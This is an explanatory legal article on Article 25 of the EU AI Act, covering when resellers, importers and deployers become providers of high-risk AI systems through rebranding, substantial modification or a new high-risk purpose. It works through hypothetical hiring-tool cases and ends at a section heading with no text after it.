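# Article 25 of the EU AI Act: when distributors, importers and deployers become providers

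## Who the provider is, and when a reseller's name on the product makes it one

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The Act bans a short list of practices, imposes detailed duties for systems it classes as high-risk, and sets much lighter requirements for other systems. Most of the high-risk duties fall on the provider, which is roughly the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. Article 25 moves those duties to a reseller, importer or customer that did not build the system but has rebranded it, changed it substantially or given it a high-risk use. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the Act in July 2026, rewriting parts of Article 25 but not changing these three triggers.

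EU product law has long treated a company that sells someone else's toaster under its own brand as the toaster's manufacturer. The AI Act follows the same model, including the CE marking and the national market surveillance authorities that police products after sale.

In a hypothetical case, a software vendor has developed a tool that scores job applications against a vacancy and gives the recruiter a ranked list. A staffing firm wants to sell the tool to employers.

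### The four roles

Article 3 of the Act defines the parties, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25* reproduces the definitions. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether for a fee or for free. "Placing on the market" means making the system available in the EU for the first time. "Putting into service" means supplying it to a user for first use, or starting to use it oneself.

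An importer is a person in the EU who places on the market a system bearing the name or trademark of someone established outside the EU. A distributor is anyone else in the supply chain who makes a system available on the EU market. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes.

If the vendor already sells the tool in the EU and the staffing firm resells it under the vendor's name, the vendor is the provider, the staffing firm is a distributor, and each employer that buys the tool is a deployer. One company can hold two roles, so a staffing firm that also runs the tool on its own candidates is a deployer as well.

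Under Articles 23 and 24, importers and distributors mostly have to check other people's work, and neither has to show how the system was trained. An importer must verify that the provider has carried out the required assessment and drawn up the technical documentation. A distributor must verify that the system comes with the CE marking, the declaration of conformity and the instructions.

### High-risk status and what the provider owes

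Article 6 classifies AI systems as high-risk in two ways. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by the product safety laws in Annex I, or is itself such a product, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product. A system can also be high-risk if its use appears in Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in areas such as education, credit, policing and employment. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives "CV-sorting software for recruitment" as an example of a high-risk use. Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task, but never a system that profiles people. A tool that scores applicants on their personal data almost certainly profiles them. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles*, released for comment in May 2026, add practical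 examples of both kinds of high-risk system.

Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider must show that the system meets the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 of the Act, a process called conformity assessment. The provider of a recruitment tool does this without an outside body, using the internal procedure in Annex VI. It verifies its own quality management system, checks its technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that the design process and the plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, known as a notified body. AI in regulated products goes through the assessment that the product law already requires.

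Providers that follow harmonised standards, the technical norms whose references the EU publishes in its Official Journal, are presumed to comply. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had by then published one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

Article 16 lists the provider's duties and Article 26 the deployer's. For the applicant-ranking tool they compare as follows.

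| Matter | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| The system itself | Meet the requirements on risk management, data governance, logging, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity; meet EU accessibility rules | Use the system according to the provider's instructions |
| Human oversight | Design the tool so that people can oversee it | Assign trained people with the authority to do so |
| Data | Govern the data used for training, validation and testing | Keep input data relevant and representative, so far as it controls them |
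| Organisation and records | Run a quality management system; keep the documentation for ten years; keep logs under its control | Keep logs under its control for at least six months |
| Before use | Complete the conformity assessment, sign the EU declaration of conformity, affix the CE marking, register the system, and put its name and contact address on it | Tell workers and their representatives before using the system at work |
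| Afterwards | Correct, withdraw or recall a system that does not comply; prove compliance when an authority asks | Monitor the system, suspend it and alert the provider if it presents a risk; tell applicants that it is in use |

Some deployers must also assess the system's impact on fundamental rights. Article 27 requires this mainly of public bodies and private companies that provide public services, so a public employment agency would have to do the assessment for the ranking tool, but an ordinary private employer would not.

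The difference between the two columns shows the extra duties a company could take on under Article 25. A deployer can meet its duties by reading the manual, training staff and monitoring the results. A provider needs to know what data went into the tool, how the developers tested it and where it fails. The staffing firm in the example has none of this information unless the vendor provides it. A provider may assess its own recruitment tool, but that is of limited help to the firm because it would be assessing work it has never seen.

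### Three triggers

Article 25(1), which the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* sets out in its amended form, applies to "any distributor, importer, deployer or other third-party". Such a party becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties in Article 16, if it does any of the following:

- (a) it puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service;
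- (b) it makes a substantial modification to such a system, and the system remains high-risk;
- (c) it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose AI system such as a chatbot, so that the system becomes high-risk.

A substantial modification is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the assessed purpose. Point (a) requires only that a company put its name or trademark on the system, while points (b) and (c) require a change to the system or its intended purpose.

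### Selling under one's own brand

If the staffing firm replaces the vendor's logo on the tool with its own and sells the tool to employers, it becomes the provider of a high-risk AI system under point (a), even though the software is unchanged. Under Article 25(2), the vendor no longer counts as the provider "of that specific AI system". The vendor presumably remains the provider of the copies it still sells under its own name.

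If the vendor is outside the EU, the same logo also determines whether the staffing firm is an importer. Suppose the vendor is in Toronto and has no European customers, and the firm, in Dublin, brings the tool to the EU market. If the tool still carries the Canadian name, the firm fits the definition of an importer, because it places on the market a system that bears the name of someone established in a third country. If the firm replaces that name with its own, it no longer fits the definition, because the name on the system belongs to a company in the EU. The firm is then the provider, rather than an importer that checks the provider's paperwork.

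Point (a) requires a system "already placed on the market or put into service", and a tool that has never been sold in the EU may not meet that condition. The ordinary definition of a provider probably covers this case. It includes anyone who "has an AI system developed" and markets it under their own name, such as a firm that commissions a tool to its own specification. The wording is less clear about a firm that buys a finished tool off the shelf and rebrands it, but general product law suggests that this firm is a provider too. Under the EU's 2008 framework decision on marketing products, an importer or distributor that places a product on the market under its own name takes on the manufacturer's obligations. The Commission's Blue Guide of 2022, its non-binding handbook on product rules, treats such a company as the manufacturer even if it had no part in design or production.

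The sensible reading of point (a) is that it applies only when the name presents the company as the source of the product, as a brand does. On this reading, "Distributed by" in the small print does not make a company a provider. A literal reading, which would cover any company whose name appears anywhere on the system, cannot be right. Article 23(3) requires importers to put their name and contact address on high-risk systems or on the packaging or documents that come with them, so an importer could become a provider just by following that rule.

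A tool that carries the staffing firm's brand in large letters and "powered by" the vendor in small ones probably falls under point (a), which requires only that the firm put its name on the tool, not that it remove the vendor's. It is less clear whether point (a) covers an employer that puts its corporate logo on the log-in screen of a tool for its own recruiters. Article 25(1) lists deployers and does not require a sale, but no outsider relies on that logo to tell who made the tool, so the product-law reason for the rule does not apply.

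### What a contract can change

Unlike points (b) and (c), point (a) applies "without prejudice to contractual arrangements stipulating that the obligations are otherwise allocated". If the contract leaves every provider duty with the vendor, and the rebranded tool turns out to mark down applicants who took parental leave, can the market surveillance authority pursue the staffing firm?

The contract may settle who the provider is, and the position of the proviso supports this view. Companies can always divide work between themselves, whether after a rebranding or a substantial modification. A proviso that only confirmed this freedom would be redundant, and there would be no reason to attach it to point (a) alone. The EU's Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 also offers a precedent. Under its Article 16, a distributor or importer that sells a device under its own name becomes the manufacturer,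 unless it has agreed with the actual manufacturer that the latter will be identified as the manufacturer on the label and bear the manufacturer's responsibilities. The arrangement is also practical. In the hiring example, the vendor holds the training data, test results and source code, and is the only party that can fix the fault.

The opposing view is that the contract only divides the work, and that the brand owner still answers to the authority. Article 25(1) provides that the rebranding company "shall be considered to be a provider", and the proviso concerns the allocation of "obligations", not that status. Article 25(2) also fits this view better, because it ends the initial provider's status whenever the circumstances in paragraph 1 occur, with no exception for contracts. If the contract controlled, the vendor could owe a provider's duties under a private agreement while no longer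 being a provider under the Act, and the authority, which is not a party to the agreement, would have nobody to enforce them against. The AI Act Service Desk, a Commission help site, similarly summarises the article as making companies that rebrand a system providers and relieving the original provider of its obligations. The summary mentions no contractual exception, though it is not legally binding. Under the Blue Guide, which covers products generally, a manufacturer may likewise subcontract the work but cannot pass its responsibilities to the subcontractor.

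The wording better supports the view that the brand owner remains answerable. That reading gives the proviso little effect, but "without prejudice" clauses in EU legislation often confirm what would be true without them. The medical devices precedent also supports the vendor-as-provider view less than it first appears to, because there the legislature wrote out the exception and tied it to a label that identifies whom the authority should pursue. Article 25 contains nothing comparable. No court has had a chance to decide the point, because the duties do not yet apply. Until one does, a staffing firm would be unwise to rely on its contract for protection, though the contract can still secure documents, technical help and compensation from the vendor. A firm that wants the vendor to remain the provider can more simply sell the tool under the vendor's name.

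### AI inside another company's product

Article 25(3) applies the same approach to physical products. Article 2(1) of the Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), covers manufacturers that sell an AI system together with their product under their own name. Article 25(3) applies to high-risk systems that are safety components of products covered by Section A of Annex I, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. The product manufacturer is the provider if the system reaches the market together with the product under the manufacturer's name, or goes into service under that name after the product is on the market.

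A lift maker that buys a vision system to stop the doors closing on passengers is the provider of that system if it sells the lift and the system together under its own name. It is also the provider if it later offers the system under its own name as an upgrade for lifts already installed. Article 25(3) has no proviso about contracts, so the lift maker cannot rely on its agreement with the supplier to avoid being the provider.

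Whether Article 25(3) applies depends largely on what counts as a safety component, a term the Digital Omnibus narrowed. The European Parliament and Council explain in the recitals that an AI system has a safety function where the provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property. Systems meant only for user assistance, convenience or performance optimisation do not have one, and being part of a regulated product is not enough. Software that groups lift passengers by destination to shorten the wait would therefore normally fall outside Article 25(3). However, the law firm Steptoe notes that a system still counts as a safety component if its failure or malfunction could endanger health and safety. The law firm Arthur Cox points out that the Commission's draft guidelines treat the AI Act's definition as autonomous, so the definitions that product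 laws often contain do not matter here.

The Omnibus also reduced the number of products that Article 25 covers. It moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B. Section B lists products that the EU regulates mainly through sectoral laws, and Article 25 does not apply to them. A manufacturer that builds a purchased AI safety component into its industrial robots therefore no longer becomes a provider under Article 25(3).

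For products that remain in Section A, a new Article 2(13) allows the Commission to limit duties under the AI Act, including those in Articles 17 to 25. It may do so only to the extent that product-specific law gives equivalent protection of health, safety or fundamental rights, and it must specify the products and duties each limitation covers. These limitations don't apply to the applicant-ranking tool, which is high-risk under Annex III.

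### When the rules apply, and the guidance still to come

The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, including the ranking tool, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under Annex I. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, but they were postponed mainly because technical standards were late and national preparations were slow. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper on modifications and the value chain, reports that the Commission had proposed to let the new dates depend on when standards and guidance became available, but Parliament and Council preferred fixed dates.

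Under Article 96, the Commission must issue guidelines on the application of Article 25 and on substantial modification, but there is no deadline for either (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96* shows the old and new wording together). The Omnibus also added a requirement for guidelines on how the Act fits with product law, which are due by 1 August 2027.

MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025) reported that in December 2025 the Commission promised both sets of guidelines for 2026. The European Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists them as separate documents, one on responsibilities along the value chain and one on substantial modification. In June 2026 CERRE described both as still in development. As of early December 2026 the Commission does not appear to have published either, even in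 draft. Its recent work on high-risk systems has been on other topics. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, of 16 November 2026, opened a consultation on the deployers' questionnaire that runs until 15 January 2027.

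## A hiring tool retrained and extended: what counts as a substantial modification

A company can become a provider under Article 25(1)(b) by substantially modifying a high-risk system, even if it doesn't rebrand the system or sell it to anyone. This trigger is more likely than rebranding to surprise a customer, because an employer that would never put its own logo on the applicant-ranking tool might well retrain it or add a feature. The definition of substantial modification also determines when the vendor must reassess its own tool after an update.

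### The definition and its baseline

Point 23 of the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed.

Whether a change counts as a substantial modification therefore depends on what the initial assessment covered. The vendor of a recruitment tool carries out that assessment itself, so it writes the document that others will later use to judge changes. Two employers could make the same change to similar tools, and only one might become a provider, because its vendor had not planned for the change.

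The word "affected" is the hardest part of the definition to interpret. Read literally, it covers even an update that improves compliance, such as one that makes the ranking more accurate. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page also points towards a broad reading, because the recital calls for a new assessment whenever a change "may affect" compliance, such as a change of operating system or software architecture. A recital helps to interpret an article but cannot override it, so the test remains whether compliance "is affected". Still, the recital's wording suggests that a new assessment can be due without proof of a breach. A workable middle reading is that compliance is affected when the original test results and documents no longer show that the changed system complies.

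A system's intended purpose includes "the specific context and conditions of use" given in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A vendor that describes its tool as suitable for entry-level shop jobs has therefore given it a narrower purpose than one that describes it as a recruitment tool.

### The new assessment, and changes planned in advance

Under Article 43(4), on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment even if the current deployer continues to use it. A retailer that substantially modifies the tool for its own HR department therefore needs a new assessment.

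Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The recital describes this kind of learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". A tool that adjusts its rankings as recruiters accept or reject its suggestions would fit that description. A tool that stays fixed until someone retrains it probably would not, but its provider can still rely on the general definition, which excludes any change foreseen or planned in the initial assessment.

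In both cases, the provider must have planned the changes, so an employer's own retraining schedule does not count, however careful it is. The employer can find out what the provider planned from the instructions for use, which Article 13 requires to list any changes determined in advance.

### A retailer turns the tool on its own staff

Daniel Schnurr, a professor of information systems at the University of Regensburg, built the CERRE paper on modifications around hypothetical cases. In one, a retailer buys a tool that screens job applications. The vendor has assessed it for ranking candidates against a fixed competency profile for entry-level retail jobs. The retailer's HR department later reconfigures the tool to evaluate existing employees for promotion, using performance reviews and attendance records, which the vendor never used to train or validate the model. The department also adds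 a feature that analyses candidates' video recordings and makes recommendations on whether they suit the job.

Schnurr concludes that these changes are likely to amount to a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not anticipate them. The conclusion is sound, and the move to promotions might be enough to support it. Annex III lists recruitment and decisions on promotion as separate uses, so the retailer has moved the tool from one listed use to another. The new data and the video feature instead raise the question of whether they affect the tool's compliance. The vendor's accuracy and bias tests don't measure how the tool treats an employee with a long sickness absence or a candidate with a speech impairment.

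The retailer would then be the provider of the modified tool and would have to assess it. Article 5 of the Act also bans most emotion recognition in the workplace, so a video feature that infers candidates' emotions from their faces or voices could be illegal regardless of the assessment.

### Four smaller changes

Schnurr then varies the case so that only one thing changes at a time, and leaves the answers largely open.

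**More job roles.** The retailer now uses the tool for every job it advertises, but still only on outside applicants and with the same data and functions. The use remains recruitment, and Schnurr regards an expansion within a single listed use as ambiguous. If the vendor's instructions limit the tool to entry-level retail jobs, ranking applicants for finance director is outside the assessed purpose. But the definition of substantial modification also requires "a change to an AI system", and the retailer has not changed the software the vendor delivered. The retailer could argue that it has only ignored the instructions, which breaches its duties as a deployer but does not make it a provider. That argument is weaker if the retailer has written new competency profiles for the other jobs and loaded them into the tool.

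**Routine retraining.** The HR department periodically retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications. The data are the same kind as before, but performance may shift slightly between demographic groups. If the vendor planned for retraining and set limits on the results, a retrained model within those limits should not be a substantial modification. Schnurr similarly argues that changes in continuously learning systems have to stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

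In an invented example of such a limit, the vendor tests the tool on a fixed set of 1,000 applications from women and 1,000 comparable ones from men. At release the tool shortlists 194 women and 200 men, a ratio of 0.97. The vendor's assessment allows annual retraining as long as the ratio stays between 0.90 and 1.10. Over three retrainings, the number of women shortlisted falls to 188, 182 and then 176, while the number of men stays at 200. The ratio therefore falls to 0.94, 0.91 and then 0.88.

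The vendor planned all three retrainings, but not a result of 0.88. If the retailer puts the third version into use, it has probably made a substantial modification and become the provider. If it tests the third version first and keeps using the second, the system in service has not changed. The Act sets no minimum ratio. If the vendor had chosen a lower limit of 0.80 and could justify it, its plan would have covered the third version too.

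**New scoring weights.** The HR department uses the vendor's settings page to change how much each criterion counts and to lower the cut-off for the shortlist. The vendor plainly foresaw that customers would change these settings, since it supplied the page, but it may not have foreseen every combination. An employer that gave most of the weight to unbroken employment would lower the ranking of applicants who had taken parental leave, even though no code or training data had changed. The sensible dividing line is the range of settings that the vendor tested and documented. The vendor can enforce it by limiting the sliders to that range.

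**A new underlying model.** The vendor replaces the general-purpose AI model inside the tool with a newer version, and the accuracy of the rankings changes significantly. This looks like a substantial modification unless the initial assessment provided for it. The vendor could hardly have tested a model that did not yet exist. At most, it could have committed to tests that any replacement must pass. The exception for learning systems does not apply, because replacing a model is not learning. Either way, the vendor made the change, so the retailer remains a deployer and the vendor must carry out any new assessment.

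Vendors often test an update on some users before releasing it to all. Schnurr points out that such a trial could count as either research on the new version or deployment of a modified system. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 separately allows real-world testing of high-risk systems, subject to a testing plan, registration, supervision by the authorities and the informed consent of the people involved. A vendor that sends a tenth of live job applications to the new model without telling anyone meets none of those conditions.

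### Why vendors may draw the first assessment broadly

The variants give the vendor a reason to make its initial assessment broad. If it tests the tool for all job levels, a range of weights and yearly retraining, its customers can make these changes without becoming providers, and the vendor can update the tool without reassessing it. A narrow assessment takes less work at first but leaves more for whoever makes the change later. Schnurr describes this as a strategic choice that determines, before any modification, how the burden of reassessment is divided along the supply chain.

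The vendor has to test the range of changes it claims to have foreseen, though. A vendor that only wrote "the customer may retrain the model on any data" would have literally foreseen retraining but would have no evidence that the result complied. For systems that keep learning in use, the technical documentation must explain how the system will stay compliant as it changes, and it would be odd to demand less of a vendor whose tool changes only when someone retrains it.

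Even a careful assessment misses something, as Schnurr illustrates with the example of a hospital that runs four AI systems from different vendors, each of which has passed its own assessment. System A estimates each patient's risk before surgery. System B uses that estimate when it suggests anaesthetic doses. System C monitors patients on the ward for deterioration, with tighter alarm thresholds for those whom A rated high-risk and looser ones for the rest. System D uses C's output to help allocate beds and plan discharges.

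The vendor of System A then recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had declared this kind of update in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But a given risk score now means something slightly different. Systems B and C may be receiving inputs outside the range on which their vendors validated them, and C's warnings may get worse although nobody has changed it.

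The definition fits this case badly. The vendor of A foresaw its change, and nobody has changed C. One could treat the four systems as a single larger one and the hospital as its provider, but the hospital only connected products it had bought, and the Act does not make clear when connected products become a single system. The monitoring duties fit better. Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after release and, where relevant, to analyse how they interact with other AI systems. The hospital must also monitor the systems it uses. But monitoring may reveal the problem only after patients have been exposed to it, so the hospital would be wise to test the whole chain before accepting an update to any part. An employer whose ranking tool relies on another vendor's CV-reading software has a milder version of the same problem.

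### Three neighbouring tests

"Substantial modification" comes from EU product law. Under the Commission's Blue Guide, as CERRE quotes it, a changed product counts as new if three conditions are met: the change alters its original performance, purpose or type in a way the initial risk assessment did not foresee; the nature of the hazard has changed or the risk has increased; and someone makes the product available or puts it into service. Software updates can count as maintenance if they do not affect compliance.

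The condition about risk would be useful for AI because it would exclude updates that only improve a system. But the AI Act's definition does not include it, and "hazard" is an awkward term for a tool whose main danger is unfair rejection. The Blue Guide's advice on paperwork is easier to apply to AI. A company that modifies a product need not repeat tests or rewrite documents for aspects that the change did not touch, but it has to show that they are unaffected. This helps a retailer much less than a vendor that adds one feature to its own tool, because the retailer does not have the original tests.

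The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, has a definition closer to the AI Act's. It covers changes after release that affect compliance with the security requirements or modify the purpose for which the product was assessed. The definition omits the AI Act's words "not foreseen or planned", but the Commission reaches a similar result by asking whether the original risk assessment already covered the new risk.

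The Commission's *CRA draft guidance* of March 2026 applies this test to software updates. A dashboard that only displays data from machines is substantially modified when an update lets it control them. Adding group chat to a messaging app is not a substantial modification if the maker assessed the risks of group chat from the start. Even a small convenience like a "remember me" login is one if the maker never considered that someone might steal the stored login tokens. The size of a change is therefore not decisive. By the same logic, one new scoring weight could matter more than a full redesign of the recruiter's screen.

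The Commission published its final guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) on 27 July 2026. cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, an unofficial guide, confirms that whether a modification is substantial still depends on its risk, not its size. Security fixes generally don't count as substantial. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a law firm's summary, reports a clarification that a fix can still count if it introduces new or increased risks, for example by materially altering data flows. Presuming the same for bias fixes in hiring tools would be riskier, because a correction that helps one group of applicants usually moves others down the ranking.

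Under the final guidance, Addleshaw Goddard explains, a modifier whose change does not affect the security of the whole product is responsible only for the modified part, and the original manufacturer is responsible for the rest. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, by contrast, the new provider takes on responsibility for the whole system. Responsibility for a ranking model would be difficult to divide anyway, since retraining can change every score the model produces.

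Some hiring tools may fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act because it generally excludes software that users only access remotely. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) adds that the Commission may address the overlap with the AI Act in future guidance. For now, the cybersecurity guidance offers a method, which Schnurr also values more than the guidance's thresholds.

Medical-device regulators have produced the most practical model. Their coordination group's guidance on software changes, revised in 2023, gives examples of significant and non-significant changes and a decision flowchart. Schnurr recommends similar lists for AI. A flowchart would suit the engineers who make the changes, but this one can't be copied as it stands. It was written for one sector, and formally it covers which changes make an older device lose its transitional treatment under the Medical Devices Regulation.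 A flowchart for hiring tools would need questions about bias and human oversight that apply to a much wider range of employers and jobs.

### How much routine updating to leave outside

Schnurr argues that routine updates should generally not count as substantial modifications. Developers update AI systems constantly, and if each update risked a new assessment, some would put off improvements. The paper proposes that the Commission's guidelines ask whether a change adds functions with new or greater risks, or significantly affects performance, bias, robustness or interpretability. The guidelines would also cover changes to the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards, and the organisation's arrangements for oversight. Including oversight arrangements stretches the Act's wording, because an employer that assigns different staff to review the rankings has not obviously changed the AI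 system.

Many small updates can add up to a substantial modification. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office could consider checking for this periodically, but warns that doing so would add to the compliance burden. CERRE discloses that its series received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, and states that these members bear no responsibility for the content. Technology companies stand to gain from a high threshold, which is a reason to read the general argument with some care, although the periodic check, if anything, goes against their interest.

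The case for a stricter line rests largely on the legislative texts. The recital uses the words "may affect", and the European Parliament's negotiating version, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces, defined a substantial modification as "a modification or a series of modifications". The final Act refers only to "a change". A vendor could argue that the legislature considered accumulated changes and decided to leave them out, although negotiators also drop words they think unnecessary. The practical argument for strictness is that the vendor of a hiring tool assesses its own product, and if it also decides which updates are routine, both decisions may go unexamined by outsiders until an authority asks.

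Comparing each new version with the initial assessment, rather than the previous version, resolves much of this dispute. The definition supports that comparison because it refers to the "initial" assessment. In the invented example, each retraining lowers the ratio by only 0.03 and might look routine to someone considering one year at a time. But the third retraining takes the ratio outside the original range, so no separate rule on series of changes is needed to conclude that it fails.

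This works only for qualities that the vendor measured and set limits for. As successive updates make the screen simpler, recruiters may gradually start relying on the ranking without checking it, even though no single release exceeds a limit. Schnurr's periodic check would be most useful in such cases. The Commission could require it only for systems that change often, which would keep costs down for everyone else.

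### Tools already in use when the rules begin

Article 111(2) uses a similar expression for a different purpose. It generally exempts high-risk systems from the Act if they were on the market before the high-risk rules start to apply, until they undergo "significant changes in their designs" (original wording, reproduced in Springlex, 2024). The original text set the cut-off at 2 August 2026, then the general start date for high-risk duties. The duties for recruitment tools now begin on 2 December 2027, so that is presumably the new cut-off for those tools.

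Recital 177 of the Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, and mentions changes of purpose as well as design. But the two tests cannot work in quite the same way, because an older tool may never have had a conformity assessment under the Act, and so has no list of planned changes to compare an update with. A vendor that wants to keep the exemption should record the tool's design, performance and usual update routine before the cut-off, so it can later show what has stayed the same.

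Losing the exemption also has greater consequences than having to repeat an assessment, because the high-risk duties then apply to the tool for the first time. Under the final cybersecurity guidance, only the substantially modified part of an older product has to be brought into compliance, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026). Article 111(2) has no equivalent limit. A retailer that adds video analysis to an older ranking tool in 2028 could therefore become the provider of a system that nobody has assessed under the Act.

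For public authorities, the exemption is temporary even if the system is never modified. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, according to the 2024 wording on the *Article 111* page. A public employment agency with an old ranking tool would have to meet that deadline, while a private employer could keep using the same unmodified tool indefinitely.

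## A general-purpose chatbot used to screen applicants: when a new purpose creates a provider

An employer can also become the provider of a high-risk system that began as an ordinary chatbot. Article 25(1)(c) covers anyone who gives a high-risk purpose to a system "which has not been classified as high-risk".

Schnurr's CERRE paper describes a supplier that releases a chatbot based on a large language model and does not market it as high-risk. Another company licenses the chatbot and builds a recruiting tool that sends it requests automatically. The tool takes a job description and a batch of CVs, inserts them into a prompt template and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons for each candidate. Schnurr concludes that the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system under point (c). Using the chatbot for recruitment, which Annex III lists, is enough to make the company a provider,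 even though nobody has retrained the model or altered the chatbot's code.

This company would probably be a provider even without point (c), because it has developed a tool and put it into service under its own name. Point (c) matters more for an employer that builds nothing and tells its recruiters to paste applications into the chatbot and interview the five applicants it ranks highest.

### Who decides what a chatbot is for

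Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the use "for which that system is intended by the provider", as the provider's documents describe it. An employer cannot rewrite those documents, so on a literal reading no customer could modify the intended purpose, and point (c) would never apply.

The Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for predictable uses outside the intended purpose. A recruiter who pastes forty CVs into a chatbot whose terms forbid this use may be misusing the chatbot without giving it a new purpose.

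A court would be reluctant to leave point (c) without effect, and could avoid doing so by looking at what the customer has written. A company that adopts a chatbot for ranking applicants usually describes the new use in a prompt template, a guide for recruiters or, if it sells the tool, a sales page. Those documents define the new use just as the supplier's documents defined the old one. On this reading, an employer changes the chatbot's purpose by issuing a standing instruction to rank applicants with it, while one recruiter's experiment is only misuse. The Act does not make this distinction explicitly, and a lot of everyday use falls between these two cases.

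### When the supplier's marketing makes the chatbot high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) start instead with the supplier. Paragraph 12 covers systems that the supplier presents as broadly usable "across a generality of contexts and functions". If the supplier's materials do not consistently limit the system's use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, and the system as high-risk. This applies particularly where the system's capabilities make such uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the supplier's examples or advertising promote them. Any limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the materials.

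If a chatbot was high-risk from the start, a customer cannot make it high-risk, so Article 25(1)(c) does not seem to apply. The supplier would remain the provider, and an employer that ranks applicants with the unmodified chatbot would be only a deployer. Oddly, the employer's role would then depend on documents it did not write. The following table shows this for an employer that has neither rebranded nor modified the chatbot.

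| Supplier's materials | Status of the chatbot under the draft | Provider when the employer ranks applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude recruitment and all other high-risk uses, clearly and consistently | Not high-risk | The employer, under point (c), if its use amounts to a new purpose |
| Offer an assistant "for any business task", with no exclusions | High-risk | The supplier |
| Exclude recruitment in the terms, but show CV screening in an advertisement | High-risk | The supplier |
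| Exclude recruitment, but not exam grading or credit scoring | Probably high-risk because of the other uses | Unclear |

In the last row, the employer uses the system for a purpose other than the one the supplier stated, but point (c), as worded, does not apply because the system was already high-risk. Point (b), on substantial modifications, requires a change to the system itself, and the employer has made none. If a supplier forgets to exclude exam grading, it could therefore be unclear who is responsible for a hiring tool.

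Article 6 sets out when a system is high-risk, and a supplier's mistake does not change whether the system is high-risk. That is a reason not to read "classified" in point (c) as referring to the supplier's own decision. Under that reading, point (c) would still apply to the employer if the supplier had wrongly treated its chatbot as not high-risk. It would also be strange if a mistake by the supplier moved the supplier's duties to a customer.

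Paragraph 12 has some support in the Act. Article 75(2), in its 2024 wording, provides for investigations of general-purpose AI systems that deployers can use directly for at least one high-risk purpose and that are suspected of not complying with the Act. This suggests that such a system may have to meet the high-risk requirements before any customer changes its purpose. Paragraph 12 also prevents a supplier from advertising a chatbot for every use and then disclaiming responsibility for the uses that carry legal duties.

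But paragraph 12 is hard to reconcile with the rest of the draft. Paragraph 10 separates the intended purpose from foreseeable misuse, while paragraph 12 uses foreseeability to decide what the supplier intended. Paragraph 14 restates point (c), including its reference to general-purpose AI systems, without explaining how it fits with paragraph 12. If most chatbots were high-risk at release, that reference would rarely apply.

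The alternative is to let the user determine the purpose of a general tool. A chatbot would then have no recruitment purpose until an employer gave it one, and the employer would become the provider. This reading fits point (c) better but the definition of intended purpose less well. It also fits the test that the law firm DLA Piper draws from the draft. Its *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* says the key issue in employment is whether the system materially influences decisions, for example by heavily affecting which candidates advance. The employer controls how much weight the chatbot's answer carries, and the supplier usually doesn't know. However, this reading could make a small shop responsible for assessing a chatbot whose training data it has never seen.

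In practice, the two approaches may often produce the same result. A supplier could hardly test a chatbot for recruitment, exam grading, credit scoring and every other use in Annex III, so it has a strong reason under paragraph 12 to exclude them all. If it does so consistently, an employer that still uses the chatbot to rank applicants falls under point (c). An exclusion can also relieve the supplier of its duty to help the new provider.

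Paragraph 12 may still change. The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, and Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) gives 23 July as the deadline for comments. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a compliance vendor's guide, reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have adopted one. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, and the Court of Justice will have final authority to interpret the Act.

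### HR staff who summarise and compare CVs

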